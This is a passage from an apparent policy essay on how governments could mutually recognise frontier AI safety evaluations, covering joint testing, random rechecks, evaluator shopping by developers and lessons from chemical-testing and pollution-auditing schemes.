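In all three, members agreed on the method in advance, and someone other than the paying customer checks the testers. Members can still refuse to follow another country's final decision. AI evaluation has some agreed principles and common software, but no comparable system for inspecting evaluators. It also has fewer qualified testers, and they have much less time. Chemical companies can plan a study years ahead, whereas an AI evaluator may get two weeks' notice.

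### From joint testing to recognition

The World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* in November 2026, with contributors from several countries. The paper recommends that countries first exchange methods and run joint evaluations, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". It also recommends reviewing major new versions of a model and retesting after a developer fixes a problem.

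This order makes sense because joint tests reveal differences that a written agreement can miss, as the three institutes found when they compared their scores on a school maths test.

Most countries are not ready for formal recognition. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries from public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that 14 had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies, aligning standards and sharing evaluation methods. Fewer than 30% had such arrangements for recognising certificates, resolving disputes and enforcing rules across borders. Because the second measure combines all three, a country could do badly on it and still be able to accept a foreign test result, though recognition does need some way to settle disagreements.

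The proposal gives no deadline or criterion for moving from one stage to the next. Institutes could set a criterion by each running the same evaluation on three models. If their scores agreed within a margin set in advance, and they understood any remaining difference, they could rely on one institute to evaluate the next model. They would go back to separate evaluations if the method changed substantially.

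### When everybody relies on the same mistake

If ten governments rely on one evaluation, a mistake in it misleads all ten. This happened with chemical testing in the United States. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories did more than a third of the country's toxicology testing, and in the 1970s investigators found that it had fabricated results. Regulators had to recheck many of the chemicals it had tested. The scandal helped prompt the laboratory rules that the OECD's system depends on.

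Random checks would limit the damage. Suppose an evaluator's software has a fault that affects every report, and another team repeats a random fifth of the evaluations. If each repeat has a 60% chance of exposing the fault, the team has a 72% chance of finding it within ten reports. Repeating all of the first three evaluations instead gives a 94% chance of finding it by the third. Governments should therefore check a new evaluator heavily at first and less often later, but never stop. The checks won't expose the fault if the second team uses the same software.

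Governments also need to know which decisions depended on a report, so that they can revisit those decisions if someone finds a mistake in it. The register could record this. If an evaluator corrected its biology test, every organisation that had relied on the old score would receive a notice.

### Choosing the most lenient evaluator

Reliance also gives developers more reason to look for a lenient evaluator, because one favourable report can satisfy several governments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect a "race to the bottom" if developers need approval but can choose who gives it. Less demanding evaluators would attract more customers, and the others would feel pressure to lower their standards.

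There is good evidence from outside AI that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how far others can rely on their results. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's regulator, on more than 400 factories. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Under the system being tested, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

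The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. A measurement of chimney smoke is also easier to check than a judgement about whether a model might deceive people. Still, the result strongly supports letting a neutral body choose and pay the evaluators. Random assignment would be difficult in AI now, because only one or two evaluators may be qualified to assess a given risk.

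Current rules regulate the use of outside evaluators but still let developers choose them. The EU's Code requires companies to explain their choice and include any available outside reports. They can go without an outside evaluator if they search early and find nobody qualified, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The Illinois law requires auditors to be independent and to have the necessary experience and access, according to DLA Piper, but the developer hires them.

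Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest accrediting a limited number of evaluators for each risk, so that they compete for places by being rigorous. This could help if the accrediting body can recognise rigour, but it would restrict the supply of evaluators when there are already too few.

Countries can be lenient too, to attract AI companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would certify countries' rules for advanced AI. Countries without certification could not import the most advanced chips, which would give governments a strong reason to keep their standards up. However, Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

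A developer can also get a misleadingly good report without finding a lenient evaluator. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of three equally careful evaluators independently has a 40% chance of missing it. If the developer hires one, it has a 40% chance of getting a clean report. If it can hire all three and show governments only a clean report, the chance rises to 78%. The register of planned tests would make this much harder if developers had to register every evaluation before it started, because a government that received one clean report could then ask what had happened to the other two evaluations.
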